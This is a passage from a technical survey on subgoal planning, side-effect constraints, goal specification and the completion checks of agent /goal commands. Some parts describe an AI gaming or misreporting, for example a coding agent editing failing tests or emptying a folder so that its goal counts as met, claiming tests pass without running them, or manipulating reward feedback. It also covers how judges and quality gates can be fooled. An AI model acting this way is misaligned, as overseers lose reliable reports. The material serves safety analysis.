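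Each subproblem now consists of moving one more report without losing any, and its width is at most 2 regardless of the number of reports. With ten reports, the domain has 30 facts and 1,048,576 states. For each of the ten subgoals, an IW(2) search expands at most 900 states.

We can go further with a feature c, the number of reports in both places:

{c = 0, u > 0} → {c increases}
{c > 0} → {c decreases, u decreases}

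The agent can now reach each subgoal in one step. If no report is in both places, it copies one. Otherwise, it deletes the original of the report that is in both. The sketch has width 0, so it is a complete policy. From OOO, it produces exactly the six plans that obey the rule about duplicates.

The algorithm SIW_R searches for a state that some rule accepts, moves there and repeats, without backtracking. Small width alone does not make the algorithm fast. Bonet and Geffner give a policy of width 0 for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but with n disks the solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, and under this policy each step is a separate subproblem.

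Their condition for solving the whole problem in polynomial time is that the width of the subproblems has a fixed bound and no sequence of subgoals returns to the same values of all the features. Our sketches satisfy the second part because u keeps falling. A program can often confirm the second part from the rules alone by looking for numbers that some rule decreases and no rule increases. *On Policy Reuse* (2024) gives the same guarantee for sketches that pass such a test.

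In Bonet and Geffner's main example, an agent on a grid carries packages to a target cell, one at a time:

| Subgoals in the sketch | Width with one package | Width with any number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | unbounded |
| Pick up a package | 1 | unbounded |
| Deliver one more package | 2 | 2 |
| Both of these | 1 | 1 |
| Both, plus getting closer to a package or the target | 0 | 0 |

Combining "pick up a package" with "put the package down" does not give a valid sketch, because the agent could alternate between them forever.

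*Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) uses hand-written sketches to solve, in low polynomial time, many benchmark domains that the same kind of search cannot solve without them. Unlike an HTN, a sketch does not have to specify how the agent achieves a subgoal. *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (2022) instead learns the sketch rules from the domain, some example problems and a chosen limit on width, usually 0, 1 or 2.

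### Subgoals proposed by language models

A language model can suggest subgoals without hand-written features or rules, but there is no guarantee about their order or difficulty. Two experiments from 2024 tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*TWOSTEP* (Singh, Traum and Thomason, 2024) divided a job between a helper and a main agent. GPT-4 proposed a subgoal for the helper in English and translated it into PDDL. A classical planner found a plan for the helper, then one for the main agent that started from the state the helper would leave behind. The two agents carried out their plans in parallel where possible. The prompt encouraged subgoals that the helper could achieve independently, and required the helper to let go of all objects at the end. A helper that kept holding the pot after boiling water, for example, would prevent the main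 agent from cooking in it.

The table gives the average number of steps over 20 tasks in each domain:

| Domain | One agent | Planner for both agents | TwoStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 64.9 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| Stacking blocks | 17.7 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| Building structures | 92.2 | 104.1 | 96.2 |
| Changing tyres | 121.4 | 121.4 | 112.3 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
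| Average | 60.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 |

The gains from GPT-4's subgoals are small. In the cocktail domain, they saved about one step in 65, while planning for both agents together made the plans 37% shorter. In the building tasks, GPT-4's subgoals made the plans longer than a single agent's. Planning with them took 564 seconds on average, compared with 663 for the joint planner, but these figures leave out the time GPT-4 took to respond.

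Singh and colleagues do not report success rates, because their system falls back on a single agent if the subgoal is faulty. This protection works only if the system plans before acting. If a model gave the helper the subgoal "the original of r3 is gone", the planner would find no way for the main agent to finish, and the system could discard the subgoal. An agent that acted on the subgoal immediately would destroy the report.

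In *Language models are robotic planners*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024) had language models write a refinement graph as C++ code. The graph linked a household goal to subgoals that a robot could each achieve with one action. A program then extracted the actions in order, without using a planner.

| Model | Exact matches with a human-written program | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15 of 20 | 93.66% |
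| GPT-4 | 14 of 20 | 94.17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 of 20 | 89.44% |

Earlier work reported overlaps of 31% to 34%, but Sharfuddin and Breaux warn against a direct comparison because they selected 20 suitable tasks out of 201. They also made the goals more precise, for example by changing "turn on light" to turning on the floor lamp in the home office. The example in the prompt was turning off that same lamp, which differs from this task only in the last action. Matching a human's program is also weak evidence about subgoals, since a different sequence could work just as well.

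TGPO, the 2026 system described in the background section, gives stronger evidence that a model can learn to propose useful subgoals. It did much better on long tasks than the variant that writes the actions itself, even though its planner can fail when the subgoals are badly ordered.

### What reliable agents must know about their environment

To tell whether one subgoal will block another, a planner needs a model of what actions do. A language model that chooses actions directly has no explicit domain model, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent reliable enough at long sequences of subgoals must contain a model of what its actions do.

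Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state.
- The probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with at most n subgoals in sequence, including choices between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

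Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An algorithm that sees only the agent's choices can then produce an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The algorithm gives the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that". Suppose a copy succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent can reset the archive after each attempt. We ask for either "more than k successes in ten attempts" or "at most k", and the agent must commit to one with its first action. The best choice is "more than" for k = 8 and "at most" for k = 9. This switch shows that about nine in ten copies succeed.

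For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.14 for sequences of 11 subgoals, 0.045 for 101 and 0.014 for 1,001. The estimate can still be poor for rare events. If an action destroys a report with probability 0.001, the largest possible error for 101 subgoals is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned about the danger.

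The theorem does not apply to our archive as it stands, because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a lost report never comes back. It also requires sequences of subgoals, since Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals about the next state even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about reliability. The algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

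The theorem shows that someone could extract a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses one to plan. It also does not establish what an agent must know when it can see only part of its environment, as agents working with files, websites and people usually do.

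## What a goal leaves unsaid: side effects and unstated limits

An agent can have an accurate domain model and a goal that correctly describes what the person wants, and still do damage. Suppose the person wants archive copies of the three reports, so the goal is arch(r1) ∧ arch(r2) ∧ arch(r3). The archive already holds a colleague's file with the same name as r2. The agent copies all three reports, which satisfies the goal but overwrites the colleague's file.

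The loss of the file is a side effect, a change the agent causes that the goal neither requires nor rules out. The person did want three copies but never mentioned the colleague's file, so the problem comes from an omission rather than from misreading an ambiguous sentence.

### Why unmentioned facts have no protection

Our domain model so far can't describe this accident, because its only predicates are orig and arch. Real systems have had the same gap. *Acting on information* (Golden, 1999) reports that the Internet Softbot, a software agent for Unix and the web, never represented file copying accurately. Golden's proposed replacement language defines an action's output as something that does not exist before the action, so the definition doesn't cover overwriting.

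To add the missing facts, let theirs(r) mean that the archive holds a colleague's file with the same name as report r, and saved(r) that this file has a backup. At the start, theirs(r2) is true and no backup exists.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy(r) | orig(r) | arch(r) | theirs(r) |
| backup(r) | theirs(r) | saved(r) | nothing |
| new-folder | nothing | folder | nothing |
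| file(r) | orig(r), folder | arch(r) | nothing |

The last action puts the report in a new folder inside the archive, where its name clashes with nothing. The agent now has three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Actions |
|---|---|
| Overwrite | copy(r1), copy(r2), copy(r3) |
| Back up | backup(r2), copy(r1), copy(r2), copy(r3) |
| New folder | copy(r1), new-folder, file(r2), copy(r3) |

All three satisfy the goal, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan overwrites the file.

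Under the frame assumption, an action changes only the facts that its effects list, so copy(r1) does not need to list everything that stays the same about r3. The assumption helps the planner predict what each action does, but it does not restrict which actions the planner may choose, so it does not protect facts that the goal leaves out. The planner can still choose copy(r2), even though its listed effects include the loss of the colleague's file.

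### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, give the example of a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They propose two kinds of condition that a person can set once, for all requests. For a condition C with variables,

- dont-disturb(C) requires every instance of C that is true at the start to stay true in every later state,
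- restore(C) requires every instance of C that is true at the start to be true at the end, unless the goal entails that it is false.

For a single fact c, dont-disturb(c) is the history goal c → G c. This is weaker than G c because it does not require the agent to fix anything that was already wrong. If everyone can read a private file when the agent starts, the agent can leave it that way. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all such conditions, so any set of them is consistent.

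Weld and Etzioni say that dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P) forbids any change to P. But their definition protects only conditions that are true at the start, and P ∧ ¬P is never true, so the constraint protects nothing. Preventing any change to P requires two constraints, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P).

In the archive, dont-disturb(theirs(f)) allows only the new-folder plan, while dont-disturb(theirs(f) ∨ saved(f)) also allows the backup plan. If the agent could make neither a backup nor a folder, it would have to refuse the request, because "don't disturb" conditions take priority over the goal.

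To enforce them, the planner checks the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. If an effect might break a condition, the planner has four options:

| Option | What the planner does | In the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accept the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Copy r1, whose name no colleague's file has |
| Confront | Prevent a conditional effect from happening | Turn on version history, if copying destroys old files only when it is off |
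| Evade | Make the condition true in another way | Back up the colleague's file before copying r2 |
| Refuse | Leave the action out and look for another | Put r2 in a new folder |

Checking one effect against one condition is quick, but the conditions can force the planner to search much further for a plan. Newer planners have techniques for handling such conditions. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study planning with a formula that must stay false throughout, such as ¬theirs(r2) ∧ ¬saved(r2). Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to a violation, and often outperforms one that discards only states that already violate the condition.

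A "restore" condition is for changes that are acceptable temporarily, such as uncompressing a colleague's file to search it. The goal takes priority over this condition. Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan for the goal, ignoring restore conditions, and then tries to add steps that clean up. With restore(theirs(f)), it may first pick a plan that overwrites the file. No later action can bring the file back, so the planner abandons the cleanup and the file is lost, even though the new-folder plan would have satisfied both the goal and the condition.

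Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this weakness and note that reconsidering the first phase could lead to an exhaustive search. They found no such problem in the cases they investigated, because most actions there were reversible. For an action like overwriting, "don't disturb" is the safer condition.

### When the agent does not know what is there

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything about the starting state. An agent that has not looked in the archive does not know whether r2's name is taken. SADL, a language for software agents that Golden and Weld (1996) presented in *Representing Sensing Actions*, has goals for this situation. Golden (1998), in *Leap Before You Look*, explains them as follows:

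- satisfy(P) requires that P is true at the end and that the agent knows it.
- initially(P) requires that, by the end, the agent knows whether P was true when it received the goal.
- hands-off(P) forbids the agent to change P.

The goal initially(theirs(r2)) requires the agent to look before it copies, because afterwards the archive will contain a file with r2's name whether or not the colleague's file was there. But an agent that looks, finds the colleague's file and then overwrites it has still achieved the goal. Golden and Weld therefore combine "initially" with "satisfy" to require that a fact has the same value at the end as at the start. In our example, this combination allows only the new-folder plan, and so does hands-off(theirs(r2)). The two differ if the agent can move the colleague's file aside and put it back later, which only "hands-off" forbids.

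Golden's planner can also act on an assumption and check it afterwards. This works well for looking up a user, but not for the assumption that r2's name is free, because copying would overwrite any file with that name before the planner could check for it.

### Planning for the fewest side effects

All these conditions require someone to name the facts worth protecting. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, instead give the planner a score to minimise, and they compare three scores:

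- the number of facts outside the goal that differ between the start and the end,
- the number of listed goals that other agents could achieve before the plan but not after it,
- the number of listed policies that would have worked for other agents before the plan but fail after it.

Suppose the colleague's goal is to read the file, from a backup if necessary, and their policy is to open it under its usual name.

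| Plan | Changed facts | Blocked goals | Blocked policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Back up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| New folder | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting changed facts ranks these plans badly. The backup is itself a change, so overwriting the file after backing it up scores worse than overwriting it with no backup. Overwriting also scores the same as making a folder. Someone could give the colleague's file a larger weight, but they would have to think of it in advance. The other two scores depend on what the colleague can still do. The score for policies is stricter, but it rates the backup plan and the overwrite plan as equally bad because both break the colleague's usual routine.

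To count blocked goals, the planner has to plan for the other agents too. After reaching its own goal, it saves a copy of the state and tries to find a way for another agent to achieve a listed goal from there. It then restores the saved state for the next attempt, and adds a penalty for each goal it gives up on.

Klassen and colleagues tested the scores in four domains where agents can easily get in each other's way. In one, a truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, which blocks the animals that live there, and it can clean up to three cells. These are the totals for ten problems, leaving out two that only add irrelevant objects:

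| What the planner minimises | Changed facts | Blocked goals (of 27) | Blocked policies (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects considered | 77 | 6 | 40 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 4 | 33 |
| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 | not reported |
| Blocked policies | not reported | not reported | 11 |

In one problem, the plan that changed the fewest facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. Planning to protect goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with at most half a second for ordinary planning. Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists of goals and policies by hand, so the experiment shows that the method works when somebody knows what others may want to do.

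### How much to protect, and compared with what

A ban on every side effect would make most goals impossible. Even the new-folder plan leaves a folder behind, and every copy uses disk space. Weld and Etzioni compare the problem to deciding how many eggs to break for an omelette. They suggest requiring the agent to use as little as possible of any valuable resource, but finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan.

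Minimising a score avoids the problem, because some plan always has the lowest score. But this also means that a planner that only minimises always returns a plan, so it would overwrite the file if that were the only way to archive r2. A person who would rather go without the archive copy needs to add a "don't disturb" condition.

Another objection is that nobody can list everything worth protecting. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, give six reasons why a person might leave something out of a goal, which we can apply to the archive:

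| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The person does not realise that the side effect can happen | They do not know that copying can overwrite a file |
| The person misunderstands what a predicate refers to | They protect "shared" files, but the model uses "shared" only for files in the public folder |
| The person does not know that a predicate exists | They have never heard of theirs(r) |
| The model has no predicate for it | The model has only orig and arch |
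| The model wrongly treats it as impossible | The model includes theirs(r), but copy(r) deletes nothing |
| The person expects the system to use common sense | They assume that no one would overwrite a colleague's file |

They expect the last reason to become more common if programs generate goals from ordinary language. Protecting every fact by default, with exceptions for the goal, helps when the model contains a relevant fact that the person did not think to mention. Protecting other people's goals also helps, but someone has to list those goals, and the agent may still disrupt any that are not listed.

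Neither approach helps if the model lacks the fact or is wrong about it. One remedy is to show the person several different plans and let them choose. Someone who sees "copy r2 into the main folder" next to "copy r2 into a new folder" may remember the colleague's file, even if the model has no information about it. This takes more of the person's time, which is a serious drawback if the agent runs many small jobs.

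Any penalty for change also needs a baseline. Klassen and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Amodei and others that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state, the obvious baseline, will resist changes it did not cause. If the colleague deletes the file while the agent is working, the agent has a reason to put it back.

Klassen et al. reply that the problem does not arise in classical planning, which assumes nobody else acts. It does arise in a shared archive. Weld and Etzioni's definition of "don't disturb" has the same limitation, because it compares states regardless of who changed them. If the colleague deletes the file, the agent's run violates the condition. "Hands-off" avoids this because it covers only changes the agent makes.

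Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, and uses this kind of baseline to remove the incentive to interfere. This result covers only environments where each action has one outcome.

The choice of baseline can still determine whether the agent overwrites the file. Suppose the colleague plans to rescue the file this afternoon, before the archive automatically deletes old files tonight. Overwriting it now makes no difference compared with the state tonight if neither the agent nor the colleague acts, because the file would be deleted anyway, but it does make a difference compared with what the colleague can do this afternoon.

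### Passing the conditions on with the subgoals

Suppose the agent splits the job by report and gives a helper only the subgoal arch(r2). The helper can then overwrite the colleague's file and correctly report success. Weld and Etzioni's planner avoids this because it checks every action against every condition, whichever subgoal the action serves, but a helper with its own planner can check only the conditions it receives.

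Writing the condition into the main goal before splitting it makes the omission detectable. The goal becomes

F(Last ∧ arch(r1) ∧ arch(r2) ∧ arch(r3)) ∧ G(theirs(r2) ∨ saved(r2)).

Subgoals that require only the three copies do not entail this formula, because the overwrite plan satisfies them but violates the formula. The designer can then add the condition to the helper's instructions, for instance in the "constraints" field of a completion contract, which the next section describes.

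Giving every helper the same "don't disturb" condition is enough if they work one after another. Any protected condition that was true at the start is still true when the first helper finishes, so the second helper must preserve it too. If they work at the same time, the protection can fail. Suppose a backup of the colleague's file already exists, and both helpers must respect dont-disturb(theirs(f) ∨ saved(f)). One helper deletes the backup to free space, relying on the file in the archive, while the other overwrites that file, relying on the backup.

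Armesto and Kolb (2026) make the same point about permissions in *Toward a Science of Intent*. A company may let an employee both draft and approve payments, but forbid them to do both for the same payment.

"Restore" conditions can fail even when the helpers take turns. Suppose the job is to search a compressed file for a phrase, and the person has set restore(compressed(f)). One helper has to uncompress the file, and another has to search it.

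| Helper | Subgoal | Why its "restore" condition does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file is uncompressed | The subgoal entails that the file is not compressed, and goals take priority |
| 2 | Know whether the file contains the phrase | The file was not compressed when this helper started |

Both helpers comply, and the file stays uncompressed. To prevent this, the agent that splits the job can record at the start which facts the condition protects, and turn them into an explicit subgoal for whichever helper acts last. Here, the subgoal is to have the file compressed again at the end.

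## What the goal's terms refer to and who judges that it is met

Even a goal that protects everything the person cares about depends on what its predicates mean. Suppose the archive's disk is full, so copy(r2) creates an empty file named r2. The program that tracks the state marks arch(r2) as true whenever the archive lists a file with that name. The goal of having all three reports archived now appears to be met, and an agent that is moving the reports will delete the only readable version of r2.

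### Outcome, predicate and evidence

This accident involves an outcome, a predicate, and evidence. The outcome is what the person wants, for example that colleagues can still read r2 next year. The predicate is arch(r2), as the domain model defines it. The evidence is the observation from which someone concludes that the predicate is true, in this case the listing.

| Case | Evidence for arch(r2) | arch(r2) | Outcome |
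|---|---|---|---|
| The file is empty, and arch(r2) means "the archive holds a complete copy" | yes | false | not achieved |
| The file is empty, and arch(r2) means "the archive holds a file named r2" | yes | true | not achieved |
| The copy is complete, but nobody has software that can open it | yes | true | not achieved |
| The copy is complete and readable, but the listing is out of date | no | true | achieved |

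A better check fixes the problems in the top and bottom rows. In the middle two rows, the predicate is true but is the wrong one, so the person needs a different predicate. A knowledge goal such as K arch(r2) doesn't fix these two rows, because it only requires the agent to know that the wrong predicate is true.

A predicate can also refer to something the agent can change. Suppose a coding agent's goal is that all tests pass, and it edits a failing test to expect the wrong answer. The goal is then met as written, but the person probably meant the tests as they were at the time of the request. "Every report in the working folder has an archived copy" has the same weakness, because an agent can make it true by emptying the folder. That goal should instead name the reports r1, r2 and r3, or refer to a list that the agent cannot edit.

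### The pointers problem

We might try to avoid these difficulties by defining goals in terms of observations. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this would miss what people want. The argument treats a person as someone who maximises expected utility using a causal model of the world. Most variables in the model are latent, which means that the person infers them from observations. Trees, other people's happiness and the content of an unopened file are all latent variables. The premises are:

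- People's values depend mostly on latent variables. They care about other people's happiness, for example, more than about the light that reaches their eyes.
- People want these variables to have certain values in reality. It is not enough for them to believe that they do.
- Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts.

An AI that uses the person's model will therefore inherit that model's mistakes, while an AI with a more accurate model may have no variable for what the person values. The pointers problem is to define what it means for variables in the world or in the AI's model to correspond to the person's latent variables, and to find which ones do, if any.

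Asking for feedback does not solve this. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a low rank to worlds with mass graves in the news, so the AI may learn to prefer mass killings that stay out of the news. Sometimes no feedback is possible even afterwards. In another example, someone pays to have a name etched on a departing spacecraft and may never find out whether it was done.

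Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, objects to imposing a translation between models from outside. Demski argues that, from the person's point of view, the AI should maximise their utility according to their own beliefs. If the person trusts the AI's more accurate model, those beliefs already include that trust. Because human beliefs are often poor, Demski means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. Wentworth replies that a general method of translation probably exists, as long as it can return an error for concepts like "ghost".

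Richard Ngo argues that a very capable AI will understand English, so a sentence is enough to pick out the right variables in its model. Wentworth answers that the AI also has to act on that understanding. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button. Ngo considers getting the AI to act on its understanding a separate problem of motivation.

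For everyday tasks, Ngo's point is stronger now than at the time of the exchange, because current language models can tell that an empty file is not an archived report. But this ability helps only if it affects the check of whether the goal is met. If a program makes that check by looking at file names, the model's interpretation of "archived" makes no difference.

### Goals when the agent's model changes

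The same problem can arise within a single agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so if it adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it no longer knows how to evaluate its goal.

Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid this, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects the idea because readings are only a proxy for what we want the agent to change, and the agent may try to manipulate the readings.

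De Blanc instead translates the goal. The old and new models both have finitely many states, with the same actions and sensor readings. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of a state is the expected value of the old utility function U under that distribution, written U ∘ φ. A program searches for φ and a reverse map that let each model predict the other's transitions and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

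In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. This is the best result from ten runs:

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 3 | 4 |
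| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as we would hope. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models.

A deeper problem is that de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Suppose the archiving agent sees only the names of files in each folder and learns from a manual that copy(r) creates shortcuts to the originals, not copies. The new model has the same structure as the old one, with "shortcut" in place of "copy". The method therefore translates "a shortcut to a deleted report" as A (archived copy only), and the agent considers the report safely moved although it no longer exists. Nothing in the structure of either model shows that the person wanted to read the report.

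In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy suggests settling the interpretation in advance. The designer defines the reward r in one fixed model, and every hypothesis the agent considers includes a map ι from its states to that model. The reward in state s is then r(ι(s)), so the goal has a meaning whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. For the shortcuts, ι could translate "a shortcut to a deleted report" as N (neither original nor copy), if the fixed model allows copying to fail. However, someone has to supply the right maps.

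Some concepts may be guaranteed to translate between agents. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables must be functions of another's, and proves that the result still holds when those conditions are met only approximately, with small errors. This supports Wentworth's reply to Demski, but only for concepts that meet the conditions.

The difficulty also depends on which part of the translation is missing. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of an AI that should produce diamond. We might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or we might know but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model. With archived files, we can usually find out what a complete copy consists of, but it is much harder to find the variable inside a language model that represents one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016)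 similarly argues that there are many such problems of varying difficulty, including changes of granularity like the extra cell in the corridor.

### Goal commands in coding agents

In 2026, several coding agents (LLM agents that write and run software) gained a /goal command. The user enters a completion condition, and the agent keeps working until the condition is judged to be met.

In Claude Code, a small, fast model judges whether the user's condition is met, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. After each turn, the model reads the condition and the conversation, then returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason that guides the next turn. The model cannot run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate.

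In Codex, the model that does the work also decides when the work is finished. OpenAI requires it to first compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* that the model must list the deliverables, match each requirement with evidence, and reject proxies for completion. For example, passing tests do not prove that a goal is met if the tests don't cover all its requirements.

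Nous Research adapted the /goal command from Codex for its agent Hermes. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes how users can add "quality gates", shell commands that must finish with exit code 0, the standard signal for success. If a gate fails, its output goes into the agent's next prompt. If all pass, a judge model reads the goal and roughly the last 4 KB of the agent's response, and returns "done", "blocked", "continue" or "wait". By default, the judge is the same model that does the work, called separately.

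These designs have different blind spots:

| What went wrong | Claude Code's evaluator | Codex's own check | A Hermes gate that runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that tests pass without running them | Can notice that the conversation contains no test result | Can run the tests | Runs the tests |
| The agent edited the tests | Can notice if the edit appears in the conversation | Can inspect the changes, but made them itself | Passes |
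| The archived file is empty | Can notice only if its size or content appears in the conversation | Can open the file | Passes, unless a test covers this |

Of the three, only the gate does not depend on a language model's judgment, but it tests just what someone wrote into the command.

### Which parts of these goals are formal

The guides recommend similar parts for a goal, which correspond to kinds of condition from earlier sections:

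| Formal kind | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Measurable end state | Outcome | Outcome |
| Condition on the history | Constraints | Constraints | Constraints |
| Permitted actions | Permission settings, separate from the goal | Boundaries | Boundaries |
| Evidence | Stated check | Verification surface | Verification, quality gates |
| Stopping on failure | Optional limit on turns or time | Blocked stop condition, budget | Stop condition, turn budget |
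| Part of a policy | none | Iteration policy | none |

The iteration policy is a rule for choosing what to try next. The six Codex parts are advice for writing a prompt, while Hermes recognises the names of its five contract fields. But in both cases a model has to interpret the content, which is ordinary language. For example, writing "Only touch services/auth" in the boundaries field does not stop the agent from editing another folder.

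This allows the same field to be read in different ways. One of OpenAI's examples asks Codex to reduce a website's response time while "keeping the correctness suite green". If this applies to the whole history, no test may fail at any point, and the goal is F(Last ∧ fast) ∧ G green. If it applies only to the result, the agent may break something temporarily, and the goal is F(Last ∧ fast ∧ green). In its explanation, OpenAI tests only the result, but it defines a constraint as something that must not regress while Codex works.

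Some conditions require only that an outcome be possible. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests that a migration to new software might count as done only if it is still possible to roll back to the old version. In the logic P-CTL*, this condition is EP Aπ F old, which means that some policy would guarantee a return to the old version, whether or not anyone ever uses that policy.

A time limit can also change what counts as success. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Read as a formula, the goal is then "done ∨ 20 turns have passed", so an agent that runs out of turns has met it. OpenAI instead gives goals that run out of budget a different status from completed ones.

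The parts with a formal meaning are the ones that a program evaluates, such as quality gates, turn counts and permission settings. Claude Code users can also write a script, called a Stop hook, that decides whether the agent may stop. A gate's meaning is the set of states in which its command succeeds, just as the meaning of an end-state formula is the set of states that satisfy it. For the three reports, we could use the command

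```
sha256sum -c /safe/archive.sha256
```

Before the agent starts, the person saves a list of the reports' checksums, which are short codes computed from their content, and the paths where the archived copies should be. The command succeeds only if the archive holds all three files with the right content, so an empty file fails. The list has to be stored where the agent cannot write, or the agent could replace the checksums, just as it could edit a test. Another gate would have to check that the originals are gone.

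Gates are less useful when nobody can fully verify the outcome. In OpenAI's example, Codex tries to reproduce a finance paper without the original random seeds or trained models. The goal is therefore a report that separates exact results, approximate results and claims that could not be tested. This replaces the predicate "the paper's results have been reproduced" with one that can be checked against the available evidence.

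### How agents adopt, pursue and drop goals

Researchers had already formalised much of what these commands do. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, describe a goal as either suspended or active. An agent adopts a goal in the suspended state, activates it when it starts work, and may suspend it again or drop it. They write a goal as g(C, E, S, π), where S is its current state and π is the agent's plan for it. C contains the rules that apply while the plan is unfinished, and E contains those that apply when there is no plan left. For an achievement goal with success condition s and failure condition f,

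C = {⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩},
E = {⟨s ∨ f, drop⟩, ⟨true, activate⟩}.

If a plan ends and neither condition holds, the agent makes another plan. In a variant with C empty, the agent finishes its current plan before testing the conditions. The /goal commands are close to this variant if we treat each turn as a plan, because they check for completion only between turns. An agent that meets the goal early in a long turn may do unnecessary work, or even undo what it has achieved.

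In the formal account, the agent tests s and f against its beliefs, so a false belief that the goal has been achieved is enough to end it. The coding agents use a verdict or an exit code instead, but a wrong verdict has the same effect. They also handle failure differently:

| Event | Formal account | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal seems impossible | Drop it | Clear it and record a failure | Stop and report the obstacle | Pause it |
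| The budget runs out | No separate rule | Depends on the user's condition | Summarise progress and stop | Pause it, by default after 20 turns |

Pausing is safer if the verdict might be wrong, because the user can simply resume the goal.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also define a reactive maintenance goal, which never ends. The agent suspends it while φ is true and activates it when φ becomes false, so that G(¬φ → F φ) holds. If someone deletes an archived copy tomorrow, an agent with this goal would replace it, assuming another copy exists. A /goal command ends once it succeeds, so Claude Code's /loop command, which repeats a prompt at intervals, is a closer match for this kind of goal.

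### Testing agents' claims against a hidden model

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how often agents are wrong about whether a plan works or a goal is possible. They used 50 tasks in five domains, and ten of the tasks were impossible. The agents received each task only in English, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was possible and whether the goal was met.

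In the offline tests, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online tests, an agent could inspect the state and act before claiming that it had met the goal or that the goal was impossible. Any action whose preconditions did not hold ended the run. The researchers tested four models with six prompting strategies offline and three agent designs online, in 1,800 runs total.

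| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Failures on solvable tasks that involved an impossible action | 89% | 84% |
| Runs that recognised an impossible task | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

The online tests were no harder in principle, because an agent could have made a complete plan from the description and then carried it out. Most agents rarely inspected the state before acting, doing so for only 7.3% of their actions.

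One of the agent designs added a critic, another call to the same model with the same history but no tools, which reviewed every action and final claim in advance. The share of runs on solvable tasks that ended with an impossible action fell only from 67% to 66%, while the share that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. This is a reason to be cautious about evaluators that only read a transcript, although Claude Code's evaluator has the easier job of judging work the agent has already done.

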